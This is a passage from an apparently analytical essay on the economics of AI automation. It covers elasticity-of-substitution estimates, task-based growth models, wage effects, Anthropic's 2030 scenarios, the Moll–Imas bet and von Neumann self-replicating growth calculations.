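σ can't be read directly from past data because technology changes along with the amount of capital. In the United States, capital per worker and the capital share have both risen since 1965. If technical progress favored neither input, those trends imply a σ above 1. But if progress itself moved work from people to machines, σ could still be below 1. For 1965–2014, Nordhaus estimated a σ of 1.19 when he assumed neutral progress and 0.83 when he allowed for a steady bias.

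Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated σ at about 1.25 from global data, while Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated it at about 0.7 for US manufacturing. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this well-known disagreement to differences in method, particularly Karabarbounis and Neiman's assumption that changes in technology are unrelated to changes in prices.

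Individual studies disagree widely, so the best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine many of them. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 that many economic models assume. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average to 0.5.

Publication bias arises when researchers or journals prefer some results to others. Suppose σ is really 0.5, and only estimates at least two standard errors above zero are published. A precise study, with a standard error of 0.1, is published if its estimate is above 0.2, so nearly all precise studies are published. A noisy study, with a standard error of 0.5, is published only if its estimate happens to exceed 1. The published noisy estimates are therefore all too high, which raises the average. Without publication bias,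 noisy estimates would scatter evenly around the true value. Gechert and colleagues instead found that less precise studies report larger values, which is a sign of publication bias.

They then gave more weight to studies with better methods and arrived at 0.3, with 0.6 as the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. Comparing industries instead of countries and using information on how firms' demand for capital responds to its cost are together enough to produce that figure. They acknowledge that best practice is subjective, so the adjustment from 0.5 to 0.3 is less certain than the one from 0.9 to 0.5.

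Other recent estimates of σ are higher but mostly below 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a long-run range of 0.45 to 0.87 from an earlier meta-analysis by Knoblach and colleagues. Autor and Kausik estimate 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for their other eleven countries, though the second estimate has wide error margins. This evidence makes it hard to defend a σ above 1 for the economy of recent decades. If that pattern holds, accumulating machines would raise output only up to a limit.

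### Do past estimates apply to machines that can do every job?

No firm in any of these studies could buy a machine able to do everything a worker does. The estimates describe how firms responded to the prices of lathes, trucks, buildings and computers, all of which needed people to run them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that even for existing technology, an economy-wide σ is little guide to whether AI will replace workers, because K combines too many kinds of capital. They cite Hendrik Houthakker, who showed in 1955 that an economy can have a σ of 1 even if every firm in it has a σ of zero, meaning it cannot substitute capital for labor at all.

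A model in Trammell and Korinek's 2025 revision shows how badly the past could mislead. Equipment and work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, and either people or robots can do the work. Anyone can build a robot at any time, for a price c. Let α be the exponent on work. At first nobody builds one, because the money earns more in ordinary equipment. As the economy accumulates equipment, each extra machine earns less relative to a worker's wage, and robots become worth building once

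equipment per worker > c × (1 − α)/α

The threshold price is about 910,000 dollars if α is 0.7, capital per worker is 390,000 dollars (the US figure for 2019), and robots wear out no faster than other equipment. If a robot costs 3.6 million dollars and never gets cheaper, and capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year, investors will ignore robots for about 70 years and then start building them. An economist who measured σ at any time in those 70 years would find that it was exactly 1. Afterwards robots and people are perfect substitutes, and the economy behaves like an AK economy.

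Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines that do all work can be built at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, whether or not economic data show signs of it beforehand. This assumes that wages keep rising and that the machines' prices don't rise with them. The argument doesn't establish when the change will happen, so it doesn't contradict Nordhaus's finding that no singularity was near.

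The old estimates are still useful because they measure how easily work and equipment can replace each other, and robots will need equipment too. When investment can produce both the robots and the equipment, a low σ between them lowers A instead of creating a ceiling. The calculation below uses the same 2019 US figures as Erdil and Besiroglu's model, with a price of $15,000 per artificial worker, but lets σ between work and equipment vary. In each row, investors choose the amount of equipment that makes total capital most productive.

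| σ between work and equipment | Equipment per artificial worker | A | Growth rate, s = 0.2 | Growth rate, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,400 | 1.51 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | $50,000 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | $113,000 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0 | $390,000 | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

At Gechert and colleagues' preferred σ of 0.3, an economy that saves a fifth of its output grows by only about 3 percent a year, even when machines do all the work. Past estimates of σ are therefore much more useful for predicting how fast an economy would grow after full automation than whether it would keep growing, and they give strong reason to doubt the fastest rates in the table. The main counterargument is that substitution might become easier over a few decades than it has been for firms with existing plants, because engineers would redesign factories and offices around cheap artificial workers.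 This is plausible, but no past data can confirm it.

### Wages while machines replace people

In a competitive CES economy, the wage is the marginal product of labor:

wage = Y^(1/σ) × B^ρ × L^(ρ − 1)

If capital accumulates while labor and technology stay fixed, only Y changes, so wages rise in proportion to Y^(1/σ). In the worked example, with capital multiplied by 10 and then by 100, wages change as follows.

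| σ | Wage with 10 times the capital | Wage with 100 times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 5.0 times |
| 2 | 1.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Infinite | unchanged | unchanged |

At σ = 2, workers' share of income falls from 65 to 16 percent, but they end up four times richer because output grows 17-fold. As long as σ is finite, labor remains at least slightly useful in ways that more capital can't fully replace, and each increase in capital makes labor more valuable. In Nordhaus's simulation, wage growth reaches 200 percent a year by year 80, while almost all income goes to capital.

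The wage gain shrinks steadily as σ increases, with no sudden break between very good substitutes and perfect ones. At σ = 20, wages rise only about 20 percent when capital accumulation raises output 35-fold. Wages can therefore rise little even when σ is finite, if it is very large.

Autor and Kausik claim that something similar has already happened. They estimate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16 percent of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it cut workers' share. They assume competitive markets, and they note that a fall in the labor share caused by market power would lower wages instead. They don't discuss how their estimate depends on units. It uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars, and measuring capital in thousands of dollars would reverse the estimate's sign, so it is not yet a sound basis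 for reassurance about automation.

With perfect substitutes, Y = AK + BL and the wage is B, however much capital accumulates. More generally, the wage can't exceed the rent on an artificial worker that does the same work. In the Cobb-Douglas economy with artificial workers at 15,000 dollars each, that rent was about 22,700 dollars a year. If their price falls by nine-tenths, to 1,500 dollars, the rent falls by only half, to about 11,400 dollars, because cheaper artificial workers make all capital scarcer relative to work, which raises the return on each dollar invested.

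According to Trammell and Korinek, once robots are in use, wage growth equals general productivity growth minus the exponent on equipment times the rate at which robot prices fall. If the exponent is 0.3 and robot prices halve every two and a half years, as computing prices did when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, wages fall unless general productivity grows by more than about 8 percent a year. If robot prices stay constant, any general improvement in technology raises wages.

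They also compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the existing workers gain as a group, although those in the occupations immigrants enter may lose. The comparison suggests that robots can't make workers as a whole poorer under constant returns to scale.

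But it leaves out what happens when robots get better and draw capital away from the equipment people use. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with one sector where robots work alone and another where people work with equipment. If robots become twice as productive, investors move capital from equipment to robots until both earn the same return. With an exponent of one third on equipment in the human sector, wages fall by 29 percent even though the economy as a whole is richer. To keep wages from falling, productivity in the human sector would have to grow at least half as fast as robot productivity.

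## Automation one task at a time and the tasks that still need people

Firms automate work in steps, but a model with a single elasticity between capital and labor treats everything people do as one input. A hospital can buy software that orders its supplies long before it can buy a machine that bathes a patient. Task models divide production into many tasks and treat automation as capital taking over one more of them. In these models, machines can completely replace people in one task while production still needs people for others.

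### Building the production function

Joseph Zeira published the basic model of task-by-task automation in 1998. In his model, output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of tasks. Labor can do any of them, and once a task can be automated, a unit of capital can do it instead. Aghion and colleagues show that output then equals technology × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labor and α measures the importance of the automated tasks. In the long run, output per worker grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology. If g is 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent a year when α is one third, 2 percent when it is one half and 10 percent when it is nine tenths.

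The capital share in this model also equals α, so two centuries of automation should have raised both the capital share and the growth rate. For most of the twentieth century, neither changed much in the United States.

Aghion and colleagues therefore change one assumption by making tasks complements, so that the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1. This elasticity measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, such as more X-rays for less nursing. Within an automated task, capital and labor are still perfect substitutes.

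Let β be the share of tasks that capital does. If capital spreads evenly over its tasks and people over theirs, each automated task gets K/β units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) workers. Putting these amounts into a CES function gives

Y = [β × (K/β)^ρ + (1 − β) × (L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and collecting the terms in β gives

Y = [β^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the CES function for capital and labor again, but β now sets how productive each input is. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function becomes

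Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

The units are chosen so that a worker without machines produces 1 unit of output a year, and so does a unit of capital when capital does every task.

Automating another task concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks, which works like labor-augmenting technology, but it also spreads the same capital over more tasks. Output rises only if each automated task already has more capital than each remaining task has labor, that is, if K/β is greater than L/(1 − β), where K is capital, L is labor and β is the share of tasks that are automated.

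### The ceiling on output

With unlimited capital, the term β²/K vanishes and output per worker reaches

Y/L = 1/(1 − β)²

The ceiling is 4 when machines do half the tasks, 100 when they do 90 percent and 10,000 when they do 99 percent. It is the product of two factors of 1/(1 − β), where β is the share of tasks that machines do. The first comes from workers concentrating on the remaining tasks. At β = 0.9, each of those tasks has ten times as many workers as it would have without machines. The second comes from substitution, because abundant machine output partly compensates for the scarcity of what people produce.

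For other elasticities the exponent is 1/(1 − σ) instead of 2, which makes the ceiling very sensitive to σ. At β = 0.9, the ceiling is 10 if tasks can't substitute for each other at all (σ = 0), 27 at σ = 0.3 and 100,000 at σ = 0.8. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling.

The table shows output per worker at σ = 0.5 for different amounts of capital, assuming that people help with automated tasks whenever that raises output.

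| Share of tasks automated | 10 units of capital per worker | 100 units | 1,000 units | Unlimited capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | unlimited |

Raising β from 0.5 to 0.99 lifts the ceiling 2,500-fold, equivalent to about 390 years of growth at 2 percent a year. But if β then stays at 0.99, growth from investment still ends. When capital is scarce, automating the last 10 percent of tasks doesn't raise output. At 10 units of capital per worker, an economy that has automated 90 percent of tasks produces as much as one that has automated all of them.

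The same arithmetic limits how much progress in one area can raise output. At σ = 0.5, if a group of tasks can be performed in unlimited quantity, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s), where s is those tasks' share of income. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent if it did only the tasks it does now. It would raise output much more if it took over tasks from people, because β would then rise.

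### Balanced growth while automation continues

Growth can continue if β keeps rising toward 1 without reaching it. Suppose firms automate a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. Then 1 − β shrinks at rate x, and at σ = 0.5 the ceiling 1/(1 − β)² rises at rate 2x. Automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year yields 2 percent annual growth, even if neither people nor machines get better at a given task.

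Capital has to grow at the same rate, so sY/K − δ = 2x in the notation of the AK economy. This determines Y/K. Once β is close to 1, capital's share of income is Y/(AK), where A is output per unit of capital when capital does everything. With A = 1, s = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the long-run results are as follows.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Growth rate | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 65% |
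| 2% | 0.04 | 55% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 25% |
| 7.5% or more | 0.15 | falls to zero |

The top row resembles the twentieth-century United States. People do an ever smaller fraction of tasks but keep earning about two-thirds of income. Automation shifts spending toward capital, while the falling prices of machine-made goods shift it back toward labor. William Baumol described the second effect in 1967, when he argued that sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending because their products become relatively expensive. Aghion and colleagues suggest that this may explain why agriculture and manufacturing have shrunk as a share of GDP as their output became cheaper.

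Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer another possible explanation for a stable labor share. They argue that the economy creates new tasks for people as it automates old ones, so β need not rise. They estimate that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but made up for only about half of them from 1987 to 2017.

The bottom row is an exception to balanced growth. If firms automate more than 7.5 percent of the remaining tasks a year, the ceiling rises faster than the economy can accumulate capital, which is at most sA − δ = 0.15 per year. Capital becomes the scarce input, output approaches AK, and the economy grows at the AK rate although people still do some tasks. A higher saving rate raises the 7.5 percent limit because investment can keep up with faster automation. At a saving rate of 0.4, the limit is 17.5 percent.

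### When labor stops being scarce

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh study this race between automation and investment in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They find a threshold beyond which labor is no longer scarce even though only people can do some tasks. In the units used here, people outnumber the work that needs them once

β > K/(K + L)

Firms then put the extra workers into tasks that machines can also do. People and capital become interchangeable at the margin, output is K + L, and the wage equals the rent on a unit of capital that does the same work. The table shows what happens as automation spreads in an economy with 10 units of capital per worker.

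| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Rent on a unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise until machines do about 70 percent of tasks, then fall by almost four-fifths before automation is complete. Investment can reverse the fall. With 100 units of capital per worker, the wage is about 30 in the model's units when 90 percent of tasks are automated, and it doesn't reach its low point until 99 percent are. Korinek and Suh conclude that wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. Otherwise, wages can fall long before machines can do everything.

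The threshold also helps show how long an almost fully automated economy would behave like an AK economy. Suppose β jumps permanently to 0.99, with A at 1, a saving rate of 0.2, depreciation of 0.05 and 10 units of capital per worker at the start. Output then grows by more than 10 percent a year for about 35 years, reaching about 150 times its initial level. After that, growth slows and eventually stops at an output of about 7,550 per worker, because some tasks still need people. This example depends on a high A. If A were one third, even complete automation would give growth of only 1.7 percent a year.

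### Weak links in the American economy

Charles Jones, a coauthor of the Aghion model, calls tasks that complement each other weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, he writes, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. He expects that if AI eventually removes nearly all of them, growth could exceed 5 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent for US output per person over the past 150 years.

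In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure this process by applying a task model to US data. The model lets the productivity of people and machines differ by task and change over time. In the March 2026 draft, they find that machines' productivity at the tasks they perform has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. In the January draft, they reported a gap of at least 5 points, using a slightly different comparison.

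Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens in their model, because firms switch when a machine costs exactly as much as a worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Productivity growth is therefore a baseline rate plus a boost equal to

capital share × (improvement rate of machines − improvement rate of people)

With a capital share of 0.35 and a gap of 3 points, the boost is about 1 percentage point a year. If the capital share rose to 0.55, the boost would be only 1.65 points. This is much of the reason growth picks up slowly in the simulations.

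In the January draft, which sets σ between tasks at 0.5, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but existing machines had improved as they did, private business would have had essentially no growth in total factor productivity (output growth that more capital and labor can't account for) from 1950 to 2023. The summary of their February talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributes around half of past growth to automation. The estimates have changed considerably within a few months, and the drafts include warnings that they may change again.

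In simulations also from the January draft, they extend the model to research. Output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would be if growth stayed constant, and 19 percent higher by 2060. Growth eventually reaches at least 5 percent a year in every scenario. In one scenario, machines take over every task and output becomes infinite at a finite date. In another, people keep a small set of tasks forever, labor's share of income rises to 100 percent, and growth falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. The paths look very similar for the first 75 years.

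Two pieces of evidence support the weak-link assumption. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of income paid to owners of computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, as expected if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor are also below 1. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute. Direct estimates of the elasticity between occupations are less consistent, and some exceed 1.

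Jones and Tonetti call the pace of automation the weak link in their results. They estimated it by asking ChatGPT what fraction of tasks each industry had automated at different dates. Errors in these estimates matter because the speed at which β rises largely determines how fast growth picks up.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a faster pace gives a very different result, even with a σ of 0.5 between tasks. The paper models the US economy to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic. Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since June 30, 2026, according to a note in 冷眸's Chinese translation of his essay, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026).

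In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which make up 62 percent of employment. AI can either help a worker do a task or do the task by itself. The scenarios are sets of assumptions with no probabilities attached.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
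| Productivity gain in that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the share of human work that AI does alone rises from about 1 percent in mid-2026 to about 27 percent by 2030. At that pace, almost 9 percent of the remaining work is automated each year, which is too fast for investment to keep up in the balanced-growth example above.

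In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations end up 34 percent higher, because workers such as electricians and nurses do the weak-link tasks that have become scarce. Total labor income hardly changes, so almost all of the extra output goes to owners of capital.

Productivity explains less than half of the 32 percent gain in GDP. Total factor productivity is 13 percent higher, and most of the rest of the gain comes from a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Capital starts at about 3.5 times annual GDP, so the addition is worth almost two years of GDP. Adding that much in three and a half years takes more than half of GDP every year, on top of ordinary investment. The extra output could not cover that, even if the whole 32 percent gain had arrived on the first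 day.

Korinek and colleagues do not model saving. They assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rent on capital, and they acknowledge that this is more than historical saving rates would deliver in five years. They argue that it is reasonable because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and builders can install in a year or two. If the capital stock rises by 1 percent instead of 3, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent above the no-AI path and average wages are 9 percent below it. Even this smaller response requires extra investment of about a third of GDP each year. The objection that this is too much investment would be weaker if computing became much cheaper, because the model has only one kind of capital and doesn't account for the extra work each dollar of chips would buy.

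The model also omits some factors that could make growth faster. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and AI in the model adds little to technology through research by 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress. Some reviewers also felt the extreme scenario is better read as a thought experiment. Anthropic describes recursively self-improving AI as a likely requirement for that scenario.

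Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's future abilities and use. When they ran the answers through the model, the median result was growth of 5.3 percent a year in 2030, close to the substantial scenario.

### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas note that even Anthropic's model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. Their own baseline of 4 to 5 percent annual growth covers only the next 10 to 15 years, and they explicitly leave aside what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.

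They don't dispute that automation can make growth explode in a Solow model, and the task model shows how quickly this could happen in theory. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 over 20 years lifts the ceiling on output from 4 to 100, an average growth rate of 16% per year, continuously compounded. Actual output could stay close to that ceiling if people saved enough.

Moll and Imas think a real growth explosion would require five assumptions to hold together:

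1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

The first two correspond directly to parts of the task model, the first to how fast β rises and the second to weak links. As machine-made goods become cheap, spending may shift to what Moll and Imas call messy jobs and relational goods, where a person's involvement is part of what the customer wants, or to goods that need scarce physical inputs. With σ below 1, fast progress in the automated tasks only speeds up that shift.

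The third combines investment and demand. Diane Coyle makes the demand argument in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), objecting that studies such as Anthropic's estimate how much AI will raise productivity but rarely examine what people will want the extra output for. This is a good reason to doubt that cheaper versions of existing office work will triple GDP. It is a weaker reason to expect a permanent limit on growth, because machine builders can buy other machines, as in the AK economy.

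On the fourth, Jones argues that damaging one link in a chain of complementary tasks can be very harmful, so the weak links that slow AI's benefits may also speed up its risks.

The fifth is not always necessary, because if artificial workers cost 15,000 dollars each, the AK economy grows at 0.25 per year even with constant technology. Rapid growth requires either machines that are already that cheap and capable or research that makes them so. The robot bodies, factories and power supplies needed for physical work are not yet that cheap.

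The five assumptions may be more likely to hold together than their number suggests. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about a third. But they are not independent, since AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably also do much of the research. The joint probability could therefore be well above a third with the same 80 percent chances, so the argument depends on how doubtful each assumption is, especially the first two.

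Moll has bet on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays the philosopher William MacAskill 40,000 dollars if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Otherwise MacAskill pays him 10,000 dollars. Three other people made matching bets, bringing the stakes to 60,000 dollars for fast growth and 240,000 against. At these odds, the two sides break even if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent. Anthropic's extreme scenario would just meet the condition. Growth of 5 percent a year would fall far short, although it would exceed growth in any year of the 1990s boom.

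### What the two sides disagree about

Most replies to the weak-link argument are about speed. The Bayesian Investor blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, in which machines improve everywhere at the pace of Moore's law and growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. It forecasts at least 30 percent by then, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way of measuring past automation but notes that nothing in it is specific to AI, so it gives optimists little reason to change their forecasts. That criticism is fair, because a calculation that takes its pace of automation from the past isn't evidence that the pace won't change.

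Weak links also don't guarantee slow growth. The GATE model, from the research group Epoch AI, includes them with a ρ of −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. Its default settings still gave growth of 23 percent in 2027, and growth usually accelerated even with much tighter bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls this far too aggressive to be plausible and looks for what the model is missing. Explosive growth is therefore possible in a model with σ below 1, but a model that produces it so easily probably omits real delays.

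Better data could settle much of the disagreement over the transition, especially data on the share of work AI does without people, the cost of the machines, and how much capital firms can add each year. Korinek and colleagues designed their scenarios so that new data would show which one the economy is following. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the camps remained far apart in discussions even when given incentives to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs explain this more than their beliefs about AI do.

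The dispute about the end state is over whether β ever reaches 1. If it does, the ceiling disappears and the growth rate depends on sA − δ, regardless of what σ between tasks was during the transition. A slow transition is not evidence against this, and Moll and Imas don't claim it is. If people insist on human teachers, priests or athletes forever, β stays below 1, and those activities eventually take up nearly all spending. Measured growth would then be slow, even though the economy could already produce thousands of times as much of everything else. Growth over the next few decades may be of little use for predicting which outcome will occur, because Jones and Tonetti's simulated paths stay close together for 75 years whether people keep a few tasks or none.

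## Robots that build robots: the condition and the measured speed

An economy can outgrow its human workforce once machines do every task in making more machines, even if people still do much other work. Ray and Mookherjee (2021) model this case in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* with a separate industry that makes robots. That industry needs capital and labor like any other, so investors can't buy any quantity of robots at a fixed price. The model holds technology constant.

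### When robots can reproduce

Trammell and Korinek describe a simplified version of the model. Suppose the economy has 100 people, and a robot does one person's work everywhere outside the robot industry and lasts one year. For the robot industry itself, one of Ray and Mookherjee's examples supplies a production function with a σ of 0.5:

robots built per year = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

Here K and L are the capital and labor in the robot industry only. With unlimited capital the first term vanishes, and each worker builds two robots a year.

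Suppose robots can't help build robots. If all 100 people move into the robot industry, they can build at most 200 robots a year, so the rest of the economy has twice the labor it had before. If capital and labor are complements there too, the ceiling on output doubles. But extra capital can't raise robot production above 200 a year, so growth stops at the new ceiling. Nearly all income then goes to people, because their work in robot-making is the only input that investment can't increase.

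The table shows what happens when the economy assigns 50 of its 200 robots to building robots and each does a fraction D of a person's work.

| D | Workers that 50 robots replace in robot-making | Robots they build with ample capital | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 40 | −10 |
| 0.75 | 37.5 | 75 | +25 |

At D = 0.4, using robots to build robots wastes them, and the ceiling stays where it was. At D = 0.75, the economy gets back more robots than it put in and can assign the extra ones to the same work. The number of robots then has no limit except the supply of capital, which investment can enlarge. If m is the number of robots one worker can build with ample capital, the condition for self-reproduction is

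D × m > 1

One robot's worth of labor, spent making robots, must produce more than one robot. A robot that lasts longer than a year must build more than one robot over its whole working life. Ray and Mookherjee call this the self-replication condition. Trammell and Korinek use an older name, the von Neumann singularity condition, which refers to John von Neumann's work with Arthur Burks on machines that copy themselves.

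The condition is easier to meet when capital can more easily replace labor in the robot industry. In a CES function with equal weights on capital and labor, as in the example, D must exceed 0.74 if σ is 0.3, 0.5 if σ is 0.5, and 0.06 if σ is 0.8. If σ is 1 or more, any D above zero is enough.

Even when the condition is met, growth can be slow or fail to occur. At D = 0.75, the robot industry does best with about 0.22 units of labor per unit of capital. After replacing the robots it uses up, it supplies the rest of the economy with 0.067 robots a year per unit of its capital. If the rest of the economy has the same production function, output per unit of total capital, A, is about 0.085. With depreciation of 0.05, an economy that invests a fifth of its output can't sustain growth, and one that invests all of it grows at 0.035 per year. Ray and Mookherjee therefore add a second condition,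 that some households are patient enough to keep saving at the return that capital earns. If both conditions hold, income per person grows without bound. Labor's share of income falls to zero if people don't shift their spending toward work that is hard to automate, though wages can still rise forever.

Consumer services don't have to meet the condition. Ray and Mookherjee show that income still grows without bound if some final goods, such as live music, always need people, as long as machines can make all the capital goods and robots. In their revised survey, Trammell and Korinek describe a case where capital reproduces itself but consumption goods come from a Cobb-Douglas combination of capital and human labor. Consumption grows at the exponent on capital times the growth rate of capital. With an exponent of one third and capital growing at 0.45 per year, consumption grows at 0.15 per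 year. If capital and labor are complements in making consumption goods, consumption levels off no matter how fast capital grows.

The condition is much stricter within the supply chain for robots. If an essential step in making their chips, bearings or motors always needs a person, D is zero for that step and the condition fails. Binder replies that such a gap matters less than it seems, because people freed from other work can fill it. If one task in 20 still needs people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That holds if people can retrain and the task takes up about a twentieth of today's work. He also forecasts that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

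### Von Neumann's expanding economy

Real machines come from many industries that supply one another. Steelworks need electricity, power stations need steel, and both need machinery. Von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could grow. He presented the model at a Princeton seminar in 1932 and published it in German in 1937, according to Zalai's *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium* (2004). It appeared in English in 1945 as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*.

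In the model, goods are made mainly from other goods, and production can be circular, with two goods each helping to make the other. Von Neumann counted the necessities that workers consume as an input to production, like coal. He assumed that people reinvest all income beyond those necessities and that the supply of labor can expand without limit. Tjalling Koopmans remarked in 1974 that the paper's influence showed how important a contribution could be without being very good economics. Solow later made the opposite assumption about labor, which suits human workers much better. Von Neumann's assumption becomes realistic with robots, which need electricity and spare parts instead of food.

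In a two-sector example of the model, the economy has machines, each with its own robot operator, and materials. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

| Use of one machine for a year | Materials used | Result at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Making machines | 10 tons | 1.9 machines |
| Making materials | none | 0.9 machines and 14 tons |

Suppose the economy has 100 machines and 500 tons of materials. Over a year, fifty machines use all the materials to build 50 new machines, while the other fifty produce 700 tons of new materials. Ten machines wear out. The economy ends the year with 140 machines and 700 tons, so both stocks have grown by 40 percent, and it can repeat the process at the larger scale.

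No other division of the machines can sustain faster growth. If a machine is worth 28 tons of materials, making machines turns inputs worth 38 tons (a machine and 10 tons of materials) into 1.9 machines worth 53.2 tons, a gain of 40 percent. Making materials turns a machine worth 28 tons into goods worth 39.2 tons, also a gain of 40 percent. No mix of the two can therefore make total wealth grow faster than 40 percent a year. That rate is the economy's von Neumann growth rate and, at these prices, also the rate of return on capital.

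An economy with the wrong mix of goods has to correct the mix before it can grow this fast. If the example starts with 100 machines but only 100 tons of materials, only ten machines can make machines in the first year, and the other 90 make materials. The year ends with 1,260 tons of materials and still 100 machines. In the second year, 76 machines can make machines, which brings the total to 166, compared with 196 in the balanced economy. From then on the economy can grow at 40 percent a year, but it stays smaller than the balanced economy.

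### The growth rate in US industrial data

Binder, of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calculated the von Neumann growth rate of a fully automated United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Part 1 (May 2026). He used official input-output tables for 2017, which record how much each of 398 sectors buys from every other. He used other government data for the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. Adding roads, water systems and public power utilities brought the total capital stock to about 34 trillion dollars.

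If people consume nothing and the economy doesn't trade, each good has to satisfy

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital stock needed

The calculation finds the fastest growth rate at which all 398 equations hold at once, and the mix of industries that achieves it. A one-sector version shows what determines the rate. If a dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of other goods, wears out 5 cents of capital and needs a capital stock of 75 cents, then 45 cents is left for expansion. The growth rate is 0.45/0.75, or 0.60 per year.

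Binder first assumes that labor is free, then adds the cost of the machines that replace it. He assumes that a robot body costs 30,000 dollars and does the work of about four full-time workers because it runs nearly around the clock. A server with eight AI chips costs 425,000 dollars, including its share of the data center, and can do the thinking of about 130 workers if Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power is right. An artificial office worker therefore requires about 3,000 dollars of capital, and a manual worker, which also needs a body, about 11,000. Both figures are below Erdil and Besiroglu's 15,000 dollars.

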